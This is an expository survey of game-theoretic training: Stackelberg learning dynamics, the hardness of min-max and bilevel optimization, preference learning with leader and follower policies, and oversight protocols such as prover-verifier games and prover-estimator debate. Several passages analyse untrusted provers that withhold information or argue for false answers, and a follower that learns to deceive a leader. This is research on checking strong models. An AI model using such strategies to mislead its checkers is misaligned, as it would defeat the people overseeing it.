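Letchford and colleagues justify their assumption of a short-sighted follower by supposing that the leader meets a new one in every round. A follower who stays has to weigh the cost of lying now against the gain later. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game tries Down once. If the reply is Left, it plays Up from then on, and if the reply is Right, it learns the even mixture. Lying costs the follower 1 immediately and gains 0.5 in every later round. If the follower values each round at $\delta$ times the one before, lying pays when

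$$\frac{0.5\,\delta}{1-\delta} > 1,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be above 2/3. A leader can reduce the temptation by waiting before it acts on what it has seen. With $\delta = 0.9$, the later gain is worth 4.5 to the follower if the leader acts at once, but less than 1 if the leader waits 15 rounds.

The players' relative patience therefore matters. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes work from 2022 in which a leader who doesn't discount the future can get honest replies from a follower who does, and still learn efficiently. The paper itself studies a setting closer to the reverse, in which the follower is more patient than the leader. That follower can start without knowing the leader's payoffs and explore them until it finds the best way to deceive the leader.

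## Training neural networks as leader and follower

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can list them all in a payoff table or solve a linear program for each one. A player who trains a network chooses its weights, which determine the probability of every response, and the payoffs are not linear in the weights.

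Training relies on the gradient, which measures how the payoff changes when each weight changes slightly. A player who keeps stepping along the gradient may reach a point where no small change helps. A larger change might still help, but finding the best weights overall is NP-hard in general. The leader and the follower it tries to anticipate therefore both have to accept local solutions.

### The leader's total gradient

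The ordinary gradient measures how the leader's profit changes with the follower held still, while the total gradient also includes the follower's adjustment. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, both firms might start at 4 units, with the leader then trying 4.1. If the follower stays at 4, the leader's profit falls from 16 to 15.99. If the follower cuts its output to its new best response, 3.95, the leader's profit rises to about 16.2.

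Let the leader choose $x$ and the follower $y$, with payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let $r(x)$ be the follower's best response. The leader's total gradient is

$$\frac{du_1}{dx} = \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x} + r'(x)\,\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial y}.$$

To find $r'(x)$ we don't need a formula for $r$. At a best response, $\partial u_2/\partial y = 0$, and this must stay true as $x$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $x$ gives

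$$\frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x\,\partial y} + r'(x)\,\frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial y^2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad r'(x) = -\frac{\partial^2 u_2/\partial x\,\partial y}{\partial^2 u_2/\partial y^2}.$$

In the duopoly, $u_1 = x(12-x-y)$ and $u_2 = y(12-x-y)$. Since $\partial^2 u_2/\partial x\,\partial y = -1$ and $\partial^2 u_2/\partial y^2 = -2$, the slope of the follower's best response is $r'(x) = -1/2$. The leader's ordinary gradient is $12 - 2x - y$, and since $\partial u_1/\partial y = -x$, the total gradient is $12 - 2x - y + x/2$. When the follower plays its best response, $y = (12-x)/2$, the ordinary gradient becomes $6 - 1.5x$, and following it leads to the Nash equilibrium at $x = 4$. The total gradient becomes $6 - x$, which leads to the Stackelberg equilibrium at $x = 6$.

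For networks the formula is the same, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. The second derivative $\partial^2 u_2/\partial y^2$ becomes a matrix with one row and one column for each of the follower's weights, so for a follower with a billion weights it would have $10^{18}$ entries. In practice, algorithms solve a system of linear equations approximately, using only products of this matrix with a vector, so they never write the matrix out.

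*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a leader who uses this gradient against a follower who reaches a local optimum in every round. Under its assumptions, the players converge to a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the leader's total gradient and the follower's gradient are both zero and each player's second derivatives satisfy the conditions for a local optimum. Random noise in training can affect which equilibrium they reach.

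A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the follower is at an optimum. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each player chooses one number to minimize a cost. The leader chooses $x$ and has cost $(x-2)^2 + y^2$, and the follower chooses $y$ and has cost $\tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 xy^2$. When $x$ is positive, the follower's cost is lowest at $y = \pm\sqrt{x}$. Its gradient is also zero at $y = 0$, but that point is a local maximum. If the follower responds optimally, the leader's cost is $(x-2)^2 + x$, which has its minimum of 1.75 at $x = 1.5$.

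An algorithm that only requires the follower's gradient to be zero also allows $y = 0$, which is a local maximum of the follower's cost. It then sets $x = 2$ and computes a cost of 0 for the leader. A follower who moves downhill from there ends at $y = \pm 1.41$, which raises the leader's cost to 2. Zhang and colleagues found that four existing algorithms got stuck at such points. Their own algorithm, PROBE, found the true solution by perturbing the follower's steps so that it moves off the maximum.

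### Letting the follower learn faster

A method that needs less computation leaves out the second derivatives. Both players follow their ordinary gradients, but the follower takes larger steps than the leader so that it stays close to its best response.

In a zero-sum game, this shortcut is exact if the follower stays at its best response. The follower's gradient is zero there, and since $u_1 = -u_2$, so is $\partial u_1/\partial y$, which makes the extra term in the total gradient zero.

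In games that are not zero-sum, however, two-speed training can produce a Nash equilibrium even though one player is called the leader. In the duopoly, even if the follower adjusts instantly, the leader's ordinary gradient is $6 - 1.5x$, so the leader still settles at 4.

Even in zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, the players can cycle. If $x$ and $y$ measure how far each player leans towards heads, from $-1$ to 1, the row player's payoff is $xy$. The row player's gradient step is $x \to x + ay$ and the column player's is $y \to y - bx$. With $a = b = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ grows by about 0.5% per step until a player reaches the end of the scale. A larger $b$ doesn't help, because the column player's payoff is linear in $y$ and has no single best response for the algorithm to track.

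Penalizing the follower for extreme strategies provides one. If the column player's loss also includes $\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$, the player's best response is $-x/\tau$, which changes smoothly with $x$. The steps then spiral inwards as long as the leader's step size $a$ is less than $\tau$ and the follower's is not too large. The preference games below use such penalties.

A follower that learns by small steps can also make a poor leader strategy look good. Suppose the leader picks a point $x$ and the follower picks a point $y$, both between 0 and 1. The leader wants to minimize the squared distance between them, and the follower wants to maximize it. The leader's best commitment is $x = 1/2$, which keeps the squared distance to at most 1/4 wherever the follower goes. But if training starts with the leader at 1/2 and the follower at 1, the leader's gradient pulls it towards 1, while the follower's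 gradient keeps the follower at 1. The leader ends up at 1 with a loss of 0, but a follower that could jump would then move to 0 and raise the loss to 1.

### How hard local solutions are to find

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied two players with smooth, directly opposed objectives. The paper defines a pair of strategies as an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. This definition treats the players alike, so it is a local version of the Nash equilibrium. In the squared-distance game, for example, both gradients are zero wherever $x = y$, but the leader's best commitment, with the follower at either end, is not such a point.

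Finding a local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-complete when $\delta$ is small enough for a solution to be guaranteed. The hardness proof requires constraints that link the players, so that one player's choice limits what the other may do. Most training problems have no such constraints, and for these the question remained open until 2026.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from a cube. Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often make one player copy the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains from bringing the two strategies closer, the other gains from moving them apart. Bernasconi and Castiglioni use this conflict to simulate a circuit, with a large distance between the players' variables representing 1 and a small distance representing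 0. Later gates disturb the variables of earlier ones, so the construction has many copies of each variable, each with a different guess at the disturbance, and at least one guess is nearly right. If a gate still fails, the players' variables there must be close together, and they encode a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem. Any solution of the game therefore solves either the circuit problem or the second one.

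Results since then have removed the remaining hopes for easy cases one by one:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, showed that any algorithm that learns about the objective only by evaluating it and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables, even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially. This doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. A single player looking for a point with a small gradient needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations.
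- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently reached a similar result and showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium between two teams of two players is PPAD-complete. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed error is still open.
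- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, considered players who choose one number each. A grid search then works for moderate accuracy, but they proved that no algorithm can be polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy unless every problem in the class CLS is easy. CLS contains the problems that are in PPAD and that a local search for improvements also solves. A deterministic algorithm that only evaluates the objective and its gradient needs at least about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ evaluations, or roughly 100,000 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

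When the leader and follower have separate objectives, training is a bilevel problem, which is harder still in the worst case. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that the decision version is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, one level above NP, even if both objectives are polynomials. They also show that nearly any function, including one with sudden jumps, can be the leader's payoff after the follower optimizes, even if both players' objectives are smooth. The jumps appear where the follower switches from one optimum to another.

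The problem becomes manageable if the follower's objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere and so has a single minimum. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) shows that without strong convexity, finding a point where the leader's total gradient is small can be intractable for a broad class of gradient methods, even if the follower's objective is convex. With strong convexity, the number of evaluations needed to bring that gradient below $\varepsilon$ depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the follower's steepest curvature to its shallowest. *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that gradient methods need at least about $\kappa^{5/2}/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, which gives the first proven gap between bilevel and min-max problems in this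 setting. The best known methods need about $\kappa^{7/2}/\varepsilon^2$.

Networks train on random samples of data, so their gradients are noisy, which further increases the computation needed. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026), in a paper on stochastic bilevel optimization, prove a lower bound on this computation proportional to $\kappa^8/\varepsilon^6$ when noise dominates. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the computation by 64, compared with 4 when the gradients are exact.

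A particular pair of networks may still train well, but in general training can't be guaranteed to reach even a local equilibrium quickly unless problems like those in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

### Training on human preferences when nothing is best

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score each response, and the language model, or *policy*, learns to write responses that score highly. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model.

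A single score can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B and of B with C will rank A highest. If it is trained on comparisons of B with C and of C with A instead, it will rank B highest.

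Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the score. Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ each write a response without seeing the other's, and a preference model estimates the probability $p(\pi \succ \pi')$ that people prefer the first. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}})\big],$$

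where $x$ is a prompt and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither player leads. Without the penalty, the solution in the example is to give A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time, and no other policy beats this mixture more than half the time.

If the players chose probabilities directly, this would be an easy zero-sum game in which each player's payoff has a single peak. The hardness results become relevant because a network's probabilities depend on its weights in a complicated way.

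### A second policy that answers the first

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policies move in turn. The leader $\pi$ writes a response $y$. The follower $\omega$ sees the prompt and the response, and writes a reply $y'$ that people should prefer. Apart from KL penalties for both players, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big],$$

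where the average runs over the prompts, the leader's responses and the follower's replies.

Since the follower sees the response the leader has drawn, the leader gains nothing by mixing. In the example, the follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B. The leader then wins 40%, 35% and 25% of the comparisons respectively, so it chooses A. Leading is a disadvantage here, because the leader would win 50% if neither player saw the other's response.

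Pásztor and colleagues give other reasons for this order. The follower's learning problem is easier because the leader's response is part of its input. The follower also learns to improve a given response, which users can have it do after training. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user wants A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. A leader's response followed by one revision includes A 67% of the time, and a second revision always adds A if it is still missing. A Nash-trained model that avoided repeating itself would do just as well, so this advantage comes from taking earlier responses into account.

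The StackelbergGDA algorithm uses different learning rates for the leader and the follower. A single network plays both parts, and the follower's prompt contains the leader's response and a request to improve it. This prompt sets the order of play, and the learning rates differ only to make training work better.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps with each method. The baselines were RLOO, an RLHF method, and Nash-MD-PG, a Nash learning method. They trained the preference model on HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 conversations that people had rated. The table shows how often a preference model favoured the row's responses over the column's.

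| | Untrained model | RLHF | Nash | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 72.1% | 60.7% | | 49.7% |
| **Stackelberg leader** | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| **Stackelberg follower** | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The leader ties with the Nash policy, so there is no sign that anticipating a follower improves the first response. The whole gain comes from the follower's second attempt, which requires an extra generation. Training on revisions matters, because the Nash model's revisions of its own responses won only 49.3% of the time. Nobody trained a follower to revise the responses of a finished Nash model. That experiment would show whether the two players need to learn together.

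Pásztor and colleagues also trained Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using feedback from a larger model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the leader's score rose from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower's fell to 61.9%. The comparison at this size doesn't include a Nash-trained model, so it's unclear how much of these changes comes from the order of moves and how much from more training on comparisons.

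### Evaluators, disagreement and instructions as players

The follower can also be the model that scores the leader's output. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STA-RLHF, which makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. The policy leads because a reward model fitted to old responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes. If developers keep refitting the reward model to new responses, the policy's choices affect its own future scores, and the total gradient accounts for this effect.

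In SGPO, from *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), the policy leads and an adversary follows by choosing the preference data that are worst for the policy, in the form of a distribution of score gaps between winning and losing responses. This is meant to protect the policy if real preferences differ from the training data, which the common method of direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't do explicitly. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and that alternating updates converge to it from nearby starting points, but this doesn't establish that a trained language model has reached it.

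*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a game to look for a preference model's mistakes. Five preference models are trained on separate parts of the data, and the variation in their predictions measures how much they disagree. The leader writes a response, and the follower sees it and writes an alternative on which the five models disagree as much as possible. The leader is trained to keep this disagreement low, so it learns to write responses that are hard to exploit.

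With KL penalties on both players, they prove that the equilibrium is unique and that two-speed training converges to it when the strategies are stored as tables. This guarantee covers the final policies, whereas the one for StackelbergGDA covers only an average over training. With neural networks, training was very sensitive to the learning rates and often unstable, so they started both players at the same speed and gradually raised the follower's relative speed to its target.

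Disagreement among the five models helped predict errors. On new prompts, their average prediction was wrong for 8% of the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 40.6% of the tenth with the most. Training raised the share of generated comparisons above the same high-disagreement threshold from 10% to 33.7%. The share that were both above this threshold and errors rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

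Those errors are measured against another language model that stood in for people. The untrained policies produced more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4% for the trained ones. By the same figures, about 44% of the untrained policies' high-disagreement comparisons were errors, compared with 29.7% for the trained policies. If human labels are the scarce resource, it could therefore be better to generate more comparisons with the untrained policies and label only those with high disagreement.

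Formenti and colleagues also compared their leader with policies trained on preferences, and it won 54.9% of comparisons against a Nash-trained policy and 50.7% against a Stackelberg leader of the kind Pásztor and colleagues trained. A follower trained against an adapting leader followed instructions better than one trained against a fixed leader. This shows that training both players helped, but testing the effect of the order of moves would also require a follower that can't see the leader's response.

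*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of language models as followers. The leader is EXP3, a simple no-regret algorithm that chooses the training instructions. Two models answer each instruction, the others judge the answers, and all of them train on the results. EXP3 raises the probability of instructions that were recently useful, and it favours hard instructions on which the two answers differ by a suitable amount.

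Hahn and colleagues tested groups of nine, eight and four models on 12 benchmarks. The strongest trained baseline was Sparta Alignment, the method they built on, which chooses instructions uniformly and trains with DPO. Their best version beat Sparta Alignment's average score by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%, but it trained with GRPO. When both methods used DPO, the differences were about 4.6%, 1.3% and −0.5%. Even these differences may not come from the leader alone, because Hahn and colleagues also changed how the models were paired.

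The leader in this system, EXP3, responds to past rewards and never estimates how its choice of instructions will change the models. Hahn and colleagues call the end point a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they describe it as one where neither side can improve given what the other is doing, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

### Checking whether training reached an equilibrium

For the Nash version, Cai and colleagues describe a check called the *duality gap*. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the first policy's payoff. Then

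$$\text{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi, \pi_2),$$

which is zero only at the equilibrium. In the example with three responses, a policy that always gives A loses to C 60% of the time, so its gap is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The Nash mixture has a gap of zero.

Nobody can test a language model against every possible opponent, but any opponent that beats it more than half the time proves that the gap is positive. The experiment by Pásztor and colleagues includes such an opponent. The Stackelberg follower revises its own leader's response without seeing the Nash model's, so the two-step procedure is a legitimate opponent in the simultaneous game. It beat the Nash-trained model 59.4% of the time, so that model's regret is at least 0.094 if we ignore the KL penalties. With the penalties, the bound could be lower. The paper doesn't measure regret, so this bound is an inference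 from its published scores.

The main experiments of Pásztor, Formenti and Hahn and their colleagues compare response quality, disagreement or benchmark scores, and do not measure how far the trained networks are from equilibrium. To test a Stackelberg leader, one could freeze it and train new followers against it from several starting points. If any of them gets a higher payoff than the original follower, the leader's payoff during training overstated how well it does against a best response, as happened with the leader that ended up at 1 in the squared-distance game.

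## Using provers and debaters to check AI answers

Developers increasingly use AI models for work that people can't easily check. One proposal has a strong model argue for its answer while a weaker but trusted checker, a person or a smaller model, decides whether to believe it. This helps only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, and in some versions of this game that depends on whether the model or the checker commits to a strategy first.

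### Prover-verifier games

In complexity theory, an interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak but trusted verifier. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a game between two neural networks. On each yes-or-no question, the prover sends a message and the verifier replies with a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, while the prover's is the logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Their interests therefore coincide when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

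The prover always speaks first, but either side can be the first to commit to a strategy, which is a rule for handling every question. An example adapted from Anil and colleagues shows why the order of commitment matters. The prover sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct answer is yes if the bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either report the bit truthfully or always send a blank. The verifier's probabilities must stay between 1% and 99% to keep the logarithms finite.

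- If the prover commits first to truthful reports, the verifier believes them. The probability of yes is 99% for a 1 and 1% for a 0, and the prover's average payoff is −2.31. If it commits to blanks, the verifier can only answer 50%, which gives the prover −0.69. The prover therefore chooses blanks, and the verifier learns nothing.
- If the verifier commits first, it can promise 99% for a reported 1 and 1% for any other message. Truthful reports then give the prover −2.31 and blanks give it −4.61, so it reports truthfully and the verifier is almost always right.
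- If both choose at once, truthful reports and a verifier that believes them form a Nash equilibrium. So do blanks and a verifier that always answers 50%, because neither side gains by changing its rule alone.

The prover prefers blanks because its payoff is logarithmic. Under both of its rules, a verifier that best responds gives yes an average probability of 50%, but a near-certain no lowers the prover's payoff far more than a near-certain yes raises it.

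Anil and colleagues compare all eight combinations of who commits first and when the players learn the question.

| Order | Complete and sound rules are equilibria | Every equilibrium is complete and sound | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the question, then the prover commits | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
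| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the question | Not always | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Verifier sees the question before committing | Not always | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer and never learns to check |

The top row covers two of the eight combinations and the bottom row covers four. The top row's result assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound rule available.

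The same difference appears in training. Anil and colleagues study a version of the bit game where the prover can mix reports and blanks. They prove that ordinary gradient descent, with a verifier that learns faster than the prover, leads to a prover that always reports a 1 and a verifier that says yes only to that report. If the prover instead follows its total gradient, which accounts for the verifier's reply, it ends up sending only blanks.

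Suppose a prover reports the bit half the time and otherwise sends a blank. If the verifier's rule stays fixed, reporting 1s slightly more often raises the prover's payoff at a rate of about 0.34 per unit of probability. But this also makes a blank more likely to mean a 0. Once the verifier adjusts, the same change lowers the prover's payoff at a rate of about 0.16 per unit of probability.

Because the total gradient takes a lot of computation for neural networks, Anil and colleagues trained for a Nash equilibrium and then tested whether the verifier would also do well as a leader. In one task, each image contained a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could see only parts of the image, and the prover could tell it where to look. After training, they treated the verifier as the leader by freezing it and optimising the prover and its messages against it. The verifier still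 accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. A verifier trained with a prover whose goal was always the correct answer accepted every false claim. These figures come from the best of four training runs on a very simple task.

### Proofs that allow some error

The guarantee for verifiers that commit first assumes a rule that never accepts a false claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that interactive proofs get much of their power from verifiers that ask random questions and tolerate a small chance of error. It shows that for such verifiers, equilibria no longer correspond to good proofs.

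One problem is that the payoffs are averages over questions. Suppose a verifier can run only one of two checks on each claim. Both checks accept every true claim, but one catches only a common kind of false claim and the other catches only a rare kind, which makes up 1% of false claims. With the logarithmic payoff, the verifier does best by running the first check 99% of the time, so it accepts 99% of the rare false claims. If its payoff depended on its worst case instead, it would run each check half the time and catch any false claim with probability 1/2. Ten independent repetitions would then all accept a false claim only about once in a thousand tries.

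Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the payoffs on the worst case and let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They call a proof system valid if the highest chance of rejecting a true claim and the highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. In their game, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

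A verifier can also check a wider range of questions by conversing with a prover. A single message is enough for problems in NP. With several rounds, a polynomial-time verifier can check anything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Using two provers who can't talk to each other during questioning extends the range further.

The experiments support part of this. In one task, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices were the same apart from their labels. The verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. When it could question the prover, its accuracy on matching graphs was nearly perfect, while the other protocols gave no improvement. A protocol with a single message from the prover does not allow this method. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to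 solve the task alone.

In a harder task, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which judged whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle inserted bug. Letting the verifier question one or two provers improved its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. A change to the training method then greatly raised the lone verifier's accuracy but had little effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, so some of the 11% gain came from a weak baseline. The worst-case results improved for every protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use their more advanced methods for worst-case or Stackelberg training, so we can't use their theorem to determine whether the trained models reached an equilibrium.

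Kirchner and colleagues trained language models over many rounds and found that the verifier became more robust. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that, in their work, a "helpful" prover argues for correct answers and a "sneaky" prover argues for incorrect ones, so the verifier learns from both. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the solver model unchanged and trains separate translators to present its solutions to the verifier.

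### Prover-estimator debate

Some answers are too complex for one verifier to check even with a prover's help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two strong models debate. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Finding a mistake can be much harder than knowing that one exists. For example, a computer can quickly tell that a large number isn't prime, but may have no practical way to find its factors. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime, and splits this into ten claims, each that a different range contains no factors. Both debaters may know that at least one of these claims is false without knowing which, so the honest debater can only guess which to challenge.

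*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that reduces this problem. The second debater, the estimator, now only has to give probabilities instead of finding the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version, which works as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from this probability matches its answer.
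2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies for the main claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs the other way.
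5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's draw.

The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's. In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives the main claim probability 0 and each subclaim probability 0.9. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, the subclaim it picks will be true about 90% of the time, so it can't profit on average by disputing the estimate.

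### Stability and the theorem

The same method could defeat an honest prover. If a claim depends on ten subclaims that are all true, an estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and conclude that the main claim is false, without being far wrong about any single subclaim. The protocol therefore needs arguments that still hold when each part is slightly in doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. If a claim holds whenever most studies support it, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. The revision uses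 each subclaim's overall probability.

For a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its decomposition is ρ-stable, it can secure an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its expected payoff to

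$$\frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This limit doesn't require stability. Without a stable decomposition, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but it won't reward the prover for incorrect ones.

Together, the two parts limit how often a prover can be wrong at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads. If the prover is wrong on a share γ of questions, the estimator's best response limits the prover's payoff to about $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}$. An honest strategy would earn about $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so a prover that maximises its payoff must keep γ small. If both players are within $\alpha < \epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of their best payoffs, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than $1 - 5\epsilon$. The theorem also requires that, on all but a share $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of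 questions, the prover can answer the subclaims and the decomposition is stable.

With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions, provided α is below about 0.00004 on payoffs that range from −1 to 1.

### Why the prover leads

The proof fixes the prover's strategy and then builds an estimator for it. The estimator starts by treating all answers as equally likely. The construction adjusts the estimates whenever the prover's strategy could be used to tell them from the truth, and stops when it no longer could. A different prover might expose different errors, so the proof doesn't give one estimator that works against every prover. The honest prover's guarantee holds against every estimator, so the prover can safely commit first.

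By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in a zero-sum game doesn't matter if the leader can randomize freely over its strategies. That alone doesn't extend the guarantee to an estimator that moves first, because the theorem behind the guarantee covers provers that are single functions from a given set and lets the estimator use more computation than the prover.

The estimator's size is at most proportional to

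$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split and $n$ is the length of the question. Each step of the estimator's computation may also consult the prover's strategy. For fixed $q$, the cost is polynomial, but it grows very quickly with $q$. With three subclaims, $q\,2^{3q}$ is about 1,500, and with ten it is about 11 billion. This conflicts with the need for stability, because evidence spread over many subclaims tends to be more stable. The formula is an upper bound, so a smaller estimator may be enough in practice.

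### What training would have to achieve

The guarantee applies only if training produces a prover whose payoff is close to the best that any available strategy could achieve, including an honest strategy that may never have come up in training. The estimator must also be close to a best response to that prover. But gradient descent may find only local solutions. The estimator's construction proves that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but it needs the true answers at every step, so it doesn't provide a way to train one.

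Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, a form of two-speed training. They also argue that one can check whether training worked from the prover's payoff, which falls below a known threshold if the prover can't give stable, answerable arguments. But a weak estimator could let a prover with wrong answers reach that threshold. The test from the previous section, which trains new followers against a frozen leader, could detect this.

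Stability also makes the training signal easier to detect. If a challenger picks subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, it may find a mistake in only one of $q^d$ debates. The new protocol needs about $\rho^d$ debates to give a useful signal, which is far fewer if $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. Training still has to find the honest strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists exploration guarantees among the requirements for a safety argument, along with good human input and continued training during deployment.

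### Honesty without a leader

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), does not need a Stackelberg equilibrium. The prover states an answer to each subclaim, and the second debater chooses which one to examine. The second debater solves a linear program that gives each subclaim a weight, minimizing the sum of the weights while ensuring that any set of mistakes large enough to overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. If the sum exceeds ρ, the argument is too fragile and the prover loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

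If the main claim is false, the prover must have gotten enough subclaims wrong to change the conclusion, so a randomly picked subclaim is wrong with probability at least 1/ρ. Over $d$ levels, the chance of catching the prover is at least $1/\rho^d$. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and running 300 debates would catch it about 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would mean judging about 970,000.

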